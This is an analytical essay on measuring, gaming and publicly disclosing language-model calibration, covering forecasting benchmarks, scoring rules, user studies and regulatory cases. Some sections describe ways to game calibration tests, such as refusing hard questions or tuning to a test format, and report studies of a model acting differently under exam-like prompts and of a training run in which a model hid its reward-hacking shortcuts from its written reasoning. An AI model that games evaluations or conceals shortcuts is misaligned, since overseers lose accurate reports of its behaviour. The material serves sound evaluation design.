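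The forecasting platform Metaculus runs such tests several times a year. During each weekly round in spring 2026, it released a new question every two hours and closed each one after 90 minutes. The forecasters were automated systems ("bots"), and most combined language models with news searches. Ten professional forecasters separately answered a third of the questions, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus had to discard 30 of the 327 questions, so even questions about real events don't always have a clear answer. It also gave some related questions less weight so that they wouldn't count several times over. The top ten bots were the same without these weights.

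On a yes-or-no question, Metaculus compares two teams by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

```
score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)
```

The team of the ten best bots averaged −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, which means it typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026 it averaged −1.25. That summer it averaged −0.26, or about 0.3% less probability, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant.

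ForecastBench, another continuing test, shows a similar trend. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

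There are two objections to the comparison between the systems and the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the different questions, which the institute agrees grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. The other objection is that forecasters on some ForecastBench questions are given the current price from a prediction market. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters did worse on these questions than they would have by repeating that price. None, including the superforecasters, did clearly better. A good score on these questions may therefore owe a lot to the market price.

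All these headline scores combine calibration with discrimination. Studies that isolate calibration disagree:

- *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used 300 questions from the market Kalshi. According to Li and colleagues, the models were systematically overconfident, and most did worse than a constant forecast. The study puts the usual ECE of superforecasters at 0.03 to 0.05 and concludes that calibration is a particular weakness of language models.
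- *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested 23 models on 1,367 events and found that all the models it selected for comparison were better calibrated than market prices. The models ranked differently on calibration, accuracy and the profit from betting on their forecasts.

The questions and models differed, so both may be right. Market prices are also not an especially demanding standard. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that their calibration varies by subject and by how far away the event is, and that prices in political markets tend to be too close to 50%.

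The strongest results also come from specialized systems, which may query several models, search for news and average the answers. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these systems, and notes that nobody yet knows how well the success carries over to less conventional questions. Metaculus comes closer to testing the models themselves by running 65 bots that use the same prompt but different models. In the spring, GPT-5.1 came first with an average score of 11.3, but its 95% interval (7.2 to 15.5) overlapped with those of the next several models. GPT-5.1 with less reasoning scored 4.6, so the name "GPT-5.1" alone doesn't identify which configuration a published result describes.

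Those scores are based on 297 questions collected over about four months. A Basel backtest uses a similar number of observations and takes a year, but the bank's model performs the same task every day. A developer may replace its general-purpose model before a forecasting test is finished, and the test covers only one of the model's many uses. The difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro's two ECEs suggests that good calibration on election forecasts would be weak evidence of good calibration on medical answers.

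### What developers could report now

For many tasks, testers can already identify the model's confidence and define a correct answer. For others, they have to make a debatable choice about how to do so, and for some they have no standard to measure confidence against.

| Task | Confidence | Correctness | Ready for routine reporting? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice and short factual questions | Stated number or token probability | An answer key | Yes, with the prompt and scoring rules |
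| Forecasts | Stated probability | What happened | Yes, after a delay |
| Coding tasks with automatic tests | Stated chance of success | Whether the tests pass | Yes, with the moment of asking |
| Scoring or rating texts | Stated chance of being close enough | Within a chosen distance of human ratings | Only for that distance |
| Long factual answers | A number for each claim | A checker's verdict on each claim | Partly, since claims depend on one another |
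| Single steps of an agent's work | No agreed definition | Several steps may be right | No |
| Advice, essays and stories | No agreed definition | No agreed definition | No |

The study by Wang and colleagues illustrates the middle of this table and the harm that miscalibration can do. They counted a model's rating as correct if it was within a set distance of the human rating, for example ten points on a scale of 100. A stricter limit would make the model look more overconfident. They also had GPT-5-nano rate about 4,000 sentences from meetings of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee by how strongly they favored tight monetary policy, and measured how the ratings moved with inflation. The slope was 0.086 for human ratings and 0.048 for the model's. When they kept only the ratings with a stated confidence above 90, which should have removed errors, the model's slope fell further,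 to 0.026.

In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that calibration can be measured even when a model answers in free text. When testers measure how often a model repeats an answer, they can count different wordings with the same meaning as one answer. For a task with many good responses, the paper suggests comparing the spread of a model's responses with the spread it ought to have. The right spread is clear if the user asks for a random number from 1 to 10, since each number should come up a tenth of the time. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4o may pick 7 on more than 60% of tries. But if the user asks which book to read next, somebody has to decide how often a well-calibrated model would recommend each book.

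## How a calibration score could be gamed

A developer that has to publish a calibration score can improve it in ways that don't make the model's confidence any more useful. In the first section's example, the model gave 200 answers at 60% confidence, 300 at 80% and 500 at 95%, and got 745 of the 1,000 right. Its scores would change as follows if it behaved differently on the same questions.

| What the model does | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
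| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States 60%, 80% and 95%, as before | 74.5% | 0.09 | 0.185 |
| States 74.5% every time | 74.5% | 0 | 0.190 |
| States 55%, 70% and 85% instead | 74.5% | 0 | 0.176 |
| Declines the 200 questions in the 60% group | 79.4% of those it answers | 0.10 | 0.168 |
| Gives a deliberately wrong answer every time, with 0% confidence | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The Brier score can distinguish always stating 74.5% confidence from honest recalibration to 55%, 70% and 85%, which ECE can't do. But it also improves when a model skips the questions it is least certain about, and it is perfect for a model that gives only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence. No developer would release such a model, but the example shows that neither score is sufficient by itself. A rule should require developers to disclose both scores, the number of refusals, accuracy over all the questions, and the table of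 confidence against accuracy.

A developer can easily produce the constant forecast by estimating the model's accuracy from a trial run on similar questions, and an estimate that is three percentage points off would still give an ECE of 0.03. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that under all the standard calibration measures, not just ECE, replacing every stated confidence with their average never makes the score worse, whatever the outcomes. In the example the average is 83.5%, and stating it every time leaves the ECE at 0.09 because the model was overconfident in all three groups. If it had been underconfident in one of them, the errors would have partly canceled and the ECE would have fallen.

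### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

A forecaster who always states the same confidence needs a good guess at the overall accuracy to score well on calibration. If the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, they can score well without that guess.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, illustrate this with a weak test, which only requires the average forecast to be close to the overall frequency. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test by keeping a running total of the forecast chances of rain minus the number of rainy days. The first forecast is 50%. After that, the forecaster announces 100% whenever the total is below zero and 0% whenever it is above. If it rains on the first day, the total is −0.5 and the next forecast is 100%. Another rainy day leaves the total at −0.5, and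 a dry day moves it to +0.5. The total always stays within 0.5 of zero, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the share of rainy days. If rainy and dry days alternate, the forecaster passes despite being certain and wrong every day after the first.

A proper calibration test checks each level of confidence separately, so it would catch this forecaster. But *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who is allowed to randomize can pass that test too, on any sequence of outcomes. Later proofs use a fairly simple method. The forecaster tracks its past errors at each level, such as 0%, 10% and 20%. Forecasts of 0% can't have been too high, and forecasts of 100% can't have been too low. So unless some level has been about right, there must be two neighboring levels where the lower has been too low and the higher too high. The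 forecaster picks between them at random. Rain reduces the error if it picked the higher level, and a dry day reduces the error if it picked the lower, so no sequence of weather can keep increasing the errors.

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extended the result to every test that doesn't reject a forecaster who announces the true probabilities. Olszewski and Sandroni extended it to tests that can reject a forecaster at any time. The argument treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature generates the weather by some random process, a forecaster who knows the process can pass by reporting its probabilities. The minimax theorem then implies that a single randomized strategy passes with high probability on every possible sequence of weather.

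The 2008 theorem has three assumptions:

- The test rarely fails a forecaster who knows the true probabilities.
- It uses only the outcomes so far and the forecasts the forecaster actually made.
- The forecaster knows the test or, if the tester picks one at random, the odds of each.

Testers can do better without these assumptions. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. The forecaster must submit a complete theory in advance, with a probability for every event after every possible history. Testers can also make gaming harder by hiding which test they chose, because no single strategy can pass every test. *Comparative testing of experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein) shows that a tester can identify which of two experts is informed by comparing their forecasts.

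*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) instead limits the processes that could be generating the data, as most scientific theories do. Under suitable limits, a tester can screen out ignorant forecasters by comparing them with an imaginary observer who knows the theory but not the details. Without such limits, beating a benchmark isn't enough. Suppose a forecaster passes if they gave the actual weather over ten days a higher probability than the benchmark did. The forecaster can pick one of the 1,024 possible sequences of rainy and dry days at random, give it a probability of zero, and raise the benchmark's probabilities for all the others, which lets them pass at least 99.9% of the time. A score that also measured the size of each win or loss, as Metaculus's does, would prevent this, because the wins are tiny and the rare loss is enormous.

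These theorems are a limited threat to exam-style tests of language models, because a model that answers 1,000 questions in separate conversations doesn't learn which of its earlier answers were right and so can't keep a tally. They matter more if a regulator follows a developer's forecasts from week to week, but the Brier score would still expose a forecaster who balances the tallies without knowing which events are likelier. A developer could also freeze a version of its model, which would give the tester something close to a complete theory because the tester could ask that version for forecasts under any circumstances.

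### Measures that reward honest forecasts

Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities may have a reason to misreport them. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) call a measure truthful if an informed forecaster gets the best expected score, or close to it, by reporting honestly. They found that the usual calibration measures are far from truthful. Their example repeats a three-day cycle in which the first day's weather is a coin flip, the second day is always dry and the third is always rainy. An honest forecaster gives the chance of rain as 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 cycles the coin flips usually won't split exactly evenly, so the honest forecaster's expected ECE is about 0.013.

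A strategic forecaster can get a calibration error of zero. They say 50% on the first day. If it rains, they say 50% again on the second day, which is certain to be dry. If the first day is dry, they say 50% again on the third day, which is certain to be rainy. Exactly half of the 50% forecasts are followed by rain. But the Brier score doubles from 0.083 to 0.167, because the forecaster ignores what they know about one day in three.

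Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score are truthful, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster can still score above zero. Someone who correctly gives 50% to every coin flip gets a Brier score of 0.25, so a regulator can't read a high Brier score as proof of miscalibration. Haghtalab and colleagues propose computing a smoothed calibration error on random subsets of the forecasts, so that the forecaster doesn't know which past errors need offsetting. Honest forecasts then come within a constant factor of the best achievable score. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) shows that a measure that takes the worst result across all proper scoring rules isn't truthful, even though each rule is.

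*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure for forecasts made one after another can both reliably separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters and be exactly truthful, meaning that forecasters gain nothing by misreporting their beliefs. The paper also constructs measures for which the possible gain from misreporting shrinks almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows, so the impossibility has little practical importance.

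For a fixed set of questions, which is how most tests of language models work, exact truthfulness is possible. Hartline and colleagues' measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error, works like this:

1. Pick a boundary at random between 0 and 1, and divide the answers into those with confidence below it and the rest.
2. In each of the two bins, subtract the number of correct answers from the sum of the confidences, and square the result.
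3. Add the two squares, divide by the square of the number of answers, and average over all possible boundaries.

The model in the example scores about 0.0072. If its confidences were instead 55%, 70% and 85%, and these were the true probabilities, it would average 0.00018 on a fresh random set of 1,000 questions, due only to chance. Reporting a constant 74.5% would average 0.00019. Reporting the true probabilities therefore scores better, but the difference is far too small to detect in a test of this size. A truthful calibration measure removes the incentive to misreport confidence but gives little reward for discrimination, so it would have to accompany the Brier score.

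A language model also selects the answer that its confidence refers to, whereas a weather forecaster is given the event to forecast. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that when there are several possible answers, a truthful yes-or-no measure is no longer truthful if it is applied only to the reported confidence. Most tests of stated confidence score only the reported confidence.

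### Practical routes

None of the practical ways to game a calibration score requires advanced mathematics or bad intentions. A team that keeps adjusting a model until its score improves may use one by accident.

A developer could tune a model's confidence to a known test format. The model might give well-calibrated answers when a prompt asks for a probability from 0 to 100, but sound as certain as ever in ordinary conversation. No published proof shows that a developer has done this deliberately, but good calibration can be limited to the material used in training. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained a network on mathematics problems to predict whether a model's answers would be right. The network's calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, was 0.061 on hard mathematics and 0.665 on factual questions.

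Choosing a favorable benchmark is even easier. Gemini 2.5 Pro's expected calibration error was 0.025 on LifeEval and 0.198 on ConfidenceBench. Choosing whether to score whole answers or individual claims can matter as much. On the same 100 mathematics problems, the model's smoothed error was 0.43 for whole answers and 0.13 for the claims within the solutions. A developer free to choose between these two accurate figures would publish the lower one.

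A model can choose which questions count by refusing others. ConfidenceBench guards against this by counting each refusal as a random guess, with an expected Brier score of 0.1875. But an honest answer with confidence c has an expected score of c × (1 − c), which is worse than 0.1875 when c is between 25% and 75%, so a model would still gain by refusing those questions. In the example, refusing the 60% group would improve the Brier score from 0.185 to about 0.172 under this rule. Accuracy would fall from 74.5% to about 68.5%, so a reader who saw both figures could spot the trick.

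Finally, a model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) compared how the openly available GPT-OSS-20B handled the same tasks in exam-like and everyday wording. The exam-like wording lengthened the model's reasoning by hundreds of characters or more, but accuracy gains were small or inconsistent. On code repair tasks, it made the model better at following the required format but did not improve the repairs.

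Ahmed and colleagues also varied what the prompt praised. Praise for caution reduced confident errors and increased hedging, while praise for competence produced shorter, riskier answers. One sentence in a test prompt could therefore improve a calibration score without any change to the model. They tested only one fairly small model, and its response to wording doesn't prove that it recognized a test. The cause hardly matters to a regulator, because either way the score wouldn't describe the model's everyday behavior.

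### Training for calibration

Developers can also improve calibration honestly, by rewarding it in training. "Mitigating LLM Hallucination" tried this on a 4-billion-parameter model, first using Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, with its stated threshold, as the reward. This failed in preliminary experiments. The model refused to answer about as often whatever the threshold was, and refused too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

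Asking the model to state its confidence worked better. The reward was:

```
reward = 1 − (1 − p)²   if the answer is correct
         −p²            if it is wrong
```

The reward is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty. If a model states confidence p in an answer whose true chance of being right is c, its expected reward is 2pc − p². This is highest when p equals c, where it comes to c², so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

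The same formula would make a useful published score, because every trick in the first table lowers it. The original model averages 0.560, and honest recalibration raises that to 0.569. The constant forecast gets 0.555, skipping the 60% group gets 0.500 if refusals score zero, and deliberate errors get zero. The score isn't a measure of calibration, though, since a more accurate model will usually score higher even if it is overconfident.

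Training on this reward had these effects on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts that played no part in the training:

| | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeyondAIME, original model | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 |
| BeyondAIME, rewarded for correctness only | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 |
| BeyondAIME, rewarded for calibration too | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 |
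| SimpleQA, original model | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 |
| SimpleQA, rewarded for calibration too | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 |

The improvement on mathematics looks real. Accuracy didn't fall, and discrimination rose along with calibration, which a constant forecast or a uniform cut in confidence could not have achieved. Some of the improvement carried over to factual questions. The researchers stress that the small model's calibration on those questions rivaled Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but both were poor. The small model's Brier score on SimpleQA was 0.341, and it could have improved that to about 0.055 by stating 6% confidence on every question.

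A related experiment shows how training can fix the measured quantity and leave others wrong. The researchers had the model state its confidence in each step of a solution, multiplied these confidences together, and rewarded the model when the product matched the final result. If a wrong solution has ten steps with a confidence of 80% each, the product is 11%, which is suitably low even though the model is overconfident about many of the steps. Using the lowest step confidence instead of the product improved calibration for individual steps (0.258 against 0.311, where lower is better) but worsened it for whole answers (0.220 against 0.166).

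To distinguish real improvement from fitting the test, an evaluator should try subjects, formats and units that the developer didn't train on, and check that discrimination improves as well as ECE. The evaluator can also check for needless refusals by requiring the model to answer the questions it declined. If the model declined 200 questions at a threshold of 75% and then gets 170 of them (85%) right, it was refusing questions it should have answered.

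### When a penalty changes only the words

Rewarding or punishing what a model writes can hide a fault without removing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a task before answering. The shortcuts were ways to earn the reward without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

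During the run, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in its solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could not act on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less. The run was small, however, and not part of any production model.

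A badly designed calibration duty could have a similar effect. If a developer faced a penalty whenever its model wrote "I am certain" and was wrong, the easiest response would be to train the model to avoid the phrase. Users would see fewer signs of overconfidence but just as many errors. A proper scoring rule is much less vulnerable, because it compares the stated probability with the outcome, and a model can't improve its expected score merely by sounding less sure. But the rule covers only what the tester scores, so a model could state modest probabilities on request and still sound completely certain in its ordinary answers.

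### Countermeasures

Proper scoring rules discourage misstated confidence on the questions that are scored, but a developer that chooses those questions can still pick ones that favor its own model. Banks similarly reported lower default probabilities where this reduced the capital they had to hold.

Secret questions help because most strategies for passing a test depend on knowing it. Secrecy is hard to maintain when a model runs only on its developer's computers, since every test question has to pass through them. The tester can ask the developer not to keep the questions but can't easily verify that it complies, so using new questions is safer. However, changing the questions makes it harder to compare scores between versions of a model. A sensible compromise is to repeat some old questions alongside new ones of similar difficulty. A model that does much better on the old ones has probably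 learned them. With forecasting questions, a model can't learn the answers in advance because the events haven't happened yet.

Outside testers can also set the prompt, the treatment of refusals and the unit of scoring before they see any results. They should test the version that customers use, with its usual instructions, and should not depend on the developer for their fees, which would give them the same conflict of interest as the rating agencies. Testing several developers' models on the same new questions, following Al-Najjar and Weinstein's idea of comparing experts, makes it harder for a developer to blame a poor score on unusually difficult questions.

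Ahmed and colleagues suggest asking a model questions in two styles to find out whether it behaves differently when tested. A tester could write 1,000 questions in exam style and 1,000 similar ones as ordinary requests, and ask the model how confident it is in each answer. If the questions are independent and the model is about 75% accurate, a difference of more than about four percentage points in average overconfidence between the two styles would be unlikely to arise by chance. The tester could usually detect smaller differences by using the same questions in both styles.

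Samples from real use are the hardest to game, because a developer can't prepare for them without improving the product. They are also the hardest to mark, because most requests have no answer key, users rarely ask for a probability, and many conversations are private. Deployers could supply material from tasks with checkable results, such as code that must pass tests or figures from a company's accounts. The tester would draw cases at random and ask for the model's confidence only after it had answered, so that the request couldn't affect the answer. This would cover a small part of what people use the model for. The tester would also have to vary the wording of the follow-up question, because a developer who knew it could prepare for it.

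## What disclosure would achieve

Even an honest calibration figure helps only if somebody acts on it, and who can act depends on its form. A developer can publish a table for each model showing how often its answers are right at each level of stated confidence. A hospital or insurer that deals with thousands of answers can use the table. Someone asking a chatbot about a rash needs to know how far to trust one answer, and an expected calibration error of 0.09 doesn't help with that. For such users, the developer can also train the model to express its confidence in each answer.

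### How users respond to expressed confidence

Most research on users concerns the confidence a model expresses with each answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a language model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

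Confidence figures taken from the models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did little better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60. The token probabilities therefore contained information about reliability that the text didn't convey.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The design exaggerates this error because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly, so the same level of trust would have been closer to their actual accuracy on an ordinary set.

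The other 179 participants read answers that varied in length and expressed certainty, regardless of the model's actual confidence. "I am sure" and longer explanations both raised participants' confidence, while "I am not sure" lowered it. The longer explanations didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's token probability. In these, participants' confidence matched the answers' accuracy more closely than with the ordinary explanations, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This step reanalyzed existing data and wasn't a new experiment, but it is reasonable evidence that matching the wording more closely to the model's confidence would help.

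Small changes in wording may considerably affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time if it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% if it began "I'm fairly sure it's", and 96% if it began "I am certain it's". The neutral "I would answer it's" also got 68%, so people treated an answer without a hedge as fairly confident. "I'm pretty sure it's" got only 52%, but that gap may be due to chance, because all these percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase.

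### When doubt helps and when it hurts

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether expressions of doubt lead to better decisions. In the preregistered experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. For two groups, half of the AI's answers expressed doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

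| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct final answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | – | 74.2% |

First-person doubt raised accuracy by nine percentage points. The effect of impersonal doubt was smaller and not statistically significant.

Kim and colleagues placed the doubt at random, so it gave participants no clue about which answers were wrong. It probably helped because the AI was no better than a coin toss, and people did better by relying on it less. The result could reverse with a more accurate system. In the first-person group, doubt lowered participants' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right, and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. If people reacted in the same way to a system that was right on 900 of 1,000 questions, the totals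 would be:

| What the system hedges | Correct final answers |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 873 |
| Every answer | 855 |
| Only the 100 wrong answers | 882 |

On these figures, hedging every answer does more harm than good once the system is right more than about 74% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the percentages come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error. But it shows how a penalty only for overconfidence could harm users if it encouraged blanket hedging. Even perfectly placed hedges would add fewer than ten correct answers, because participants accepted 48% of the wrong answers that came with a warning.

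Developers also have a commercial reason to keep their models from expressing doubt. In one study, participants who saw a system express doubt in the first person rated their willingness to use it at 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no doubt expressed.

None of these experiments tested a calibration figure published once per model. Few people will look up a system card before they ask a question, so the direct effect on ordinary users is probably small. Disclosure could even be harmful if a company advertised its model as "well calibrated" and people checked its answers less. People already check much less when they see an AI answer. Participants without the AI reported drawing on their own internet searches for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for those who saw AI answers that expressed no doubt.

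### Deployers and insurers

A published table is more useful to deployers, because they decide in advance which answers to check. Suppose a model gives a company 10,000 answers, each with 95% confidence. Checking an answer costs $2 and catches any error, and each missed error costs $30.

| True accuracy | Cost of checking everything | Cost of checking nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | $20,000 | $15,000 |
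| 85% | $20,000 | $45,000 |

If the company believes the stated confidence, it will skip the checks. If the true accuracy is 85%, as in the first section's example, skipping them costs it $25,000. A table from the developer showing the 85% accuracy would have prevented the mistake, provided that the company's questions resembled those the developer tested.

Sometimes a program, rather than a person, acts on a model's confidence. Hu and colleagues point out that AI agents repeatedly decide whether to act, gather evidence, verify results or ask for help. A deployer that tells an agent to ask for help when its confidence is below 90% needs to know how often the agent is right when it is 90% confident.

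Insurers have a similar interest. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when their chatbots invent answers. An insurer that covered the company in the example and believed the 95% would expect only a third of the losses that actually occurred. But a calibration table would give the insurer only part of what it needs, because an average error rate doesn't measure the risk of many claims arriving together. Many of its customers may use the same model, and one faulty update could lead to claims from all of them at once.

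### What published VaR figures revealed

Banks' value-at-risk (VaR) disclosures are a test of whether published risk figures are informative. The economist Philippe Jorion studied eight large banks from 1994 to 2000 and found that their published VaRs predicted how much their trading income would vary. *How Banks’ Value-at-Risk Disclosures Predict their Total and Priced Risk* (Liu, Ryan and Tan, 2004) extended his findings to a larger sample. Publication also became nearly universal, with 47 of 55 banks disclosing information on market risk in 2000 and 43 of 44 in 2002, according to Basel Committee surveys cited in Jorion's *Risk in Financial Reporting*.

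Predicting variability is a fairly easy test, since a bank that trades more will have both a higher VaR and larger swings in income. In *What Market Risk Capital Reporting Tells Us about Bank Risk*, Hirtle examined the capital that banks reported holding against market risk, which they calculated mainly from VaR. Changes in a bank's reported capital strongly predicted changes in the volatility of its trading revenue, but differences between banks gave little information beyond the relative size of their trading accounts.

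Pérignon and Smith (2010), in *The level and quality of Value-at-Risk disclosure by commercial banks*, built an index of how much American and international banks disclosed about market risk. The amount generally rose between 1996 and 2005, but the VaR figures did not become more accurate. Their quality also depended on the bank's method. Pérignon and Smith found that VaRs calculated by historical simulation, by far the most popular method, contained very little information about future volatility. Historical simulation applies past market movements to the bank's current portfolio. Its VaRs are probably uninformative because they respond slowly to market turbulence, which also contributed to the exceptions of 2008.

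If calibration figures work like VaR figures, they will be more useful for tracking one developer's models over time than for comparing developers, unless everyone uses the same test. A rule should also specify what developers must disclose, because companies can publish more every year without becoming more informative. These studies show only that VaR figures contained information, not that investors used it or that banks took less risk because they had to publish the figures. The same doubt applies to rating agencies' performance statistics.

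### When publication changes behavior

Other mandatory disclosures have sometimes changed behavior a great deal. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argued that disclosure works when it becomes part of the everyday decisions of both the people who read it and the organizations that publish it. A grade in a restaurant window meets this condition. Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades in 1998, and Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores rose and customers responded to the grades. They also estimated that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%. In 2019, however, Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found no convincing evidence of a health benefit, so it is doubtful that the grades made the food safer.

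Publication can also do harm. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how sick the patients were. In 2003, David Dranove and colleagues concluded that hospitals and surgeons had responded partly by avoiding the sickest patients, whose health suffered as a result. The adjustment was supposed to remove this incentive, but doctors had information about their patients that the formula left out. A developer that wanted a better calibration score could likewise train its model to decline difficult medical questions.

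A calibration table in a system card is much less visible than a restaurant grade in a window. Its readers would mostly be deployers, researchers, journalists and rival developers. Disclosure might still work, because a developer can't publish the figure without measuring it, and a large customer could ask why a competitor's model does better. Requiring every developer to disclose would also remove the disadvantage of being the only company to publish a poor score. I think this effect on developers is the best reason to expect much from disclosure, but it is a guess about incentives, and the restaurant grades are a warning that scores can improve when the thing they measure does not.

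### The Pieces Technologies settlement

Regulators can treat a published figure as a promise and punish the company if the figure is false. Texas came close to doing so in 2024 with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company had announced that the software had drafted more than 5.4 million summaries.

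According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces advertised that "critical" hallucinations occurred at a rate below 0.001%, and "severe" ones at a rate below one in 100,000. The two limits are equal, so a hospital would need the definitions of "critical" and "severe" to know how the rates differed. It would also need to know whether Pieces was counting summaries or statements. At most 54 of the 5.4 million summaries would contain a severe error if the rate was per summary, but as many as 2,700 would if it was per statement and each summary contained 50 statements.

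Showing that the rate is this low takes a very large sample. If reviewers check n summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To support a claim of less than one in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Finding none in 1,000 summaries would show, with the same confidence, only that the rate was below about 0.3%, which is 300 times the advertised limit.

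Texas attorney general Ken Paxton found that figures advertised by Pieces, a health care AI company, were "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they might have broken the state's consumer law. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its advertised rate. Under the settlement, its advertising must clearly disclose the definition of each accuracy measure and how the company calculates it, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*.

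Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that Pieces can have an outside auditor substantiate its claims instead of disclosing what the measures mean. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm* (2024) quotes the requirement that the advertised figures be "consistent with, and substantiated by" the auditor's findings, but its summary gives the impression that the audit is compulsory.

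Whichever option it chooses, Pieces must give customers documents that describe the data and models used in training, the product's known limitations and its foreseeable misuses. According to Kelley Drye, it must also give them whatever they reasonably need to "monitor for patterns of inaccuracy". A hospital could use this information to find where the software fails, which the advertised rates did not reveal.

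The settlement lasts five years, with periodic monitoring by the state (Rangel, 2024, *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*). Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces paid nothing. According to Manatt, if Pieces breaks the agreement, the breach will count as initial evidence that it also broke the consumer law. The company told HIPAA Journal that the state could rescind the agreement after one year on request.

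Hospitals need both options, the definition and the audit, because a clearly defined number may be false and they may misunderstand an audited one. The duty to explain measures applies only to figures that Pieces advertises, so the company can avoid it by advertising none. Most frontier developers already publish no calibration figures, and cases like this one give them another reason not to start.

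The closest later case concerned Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. National Law Review reports that the company advertised 98% accuracy, but that independent testing found 53% on general-purpose content. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, alleged that Workado had trained the underlying model to classify only academic text. The agency approved a final order on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC’s AI Crackdown Continues*. The order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claims about the tool's accuracy and to keep that evidence. An FTC official also argued that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate companies to reach customers.

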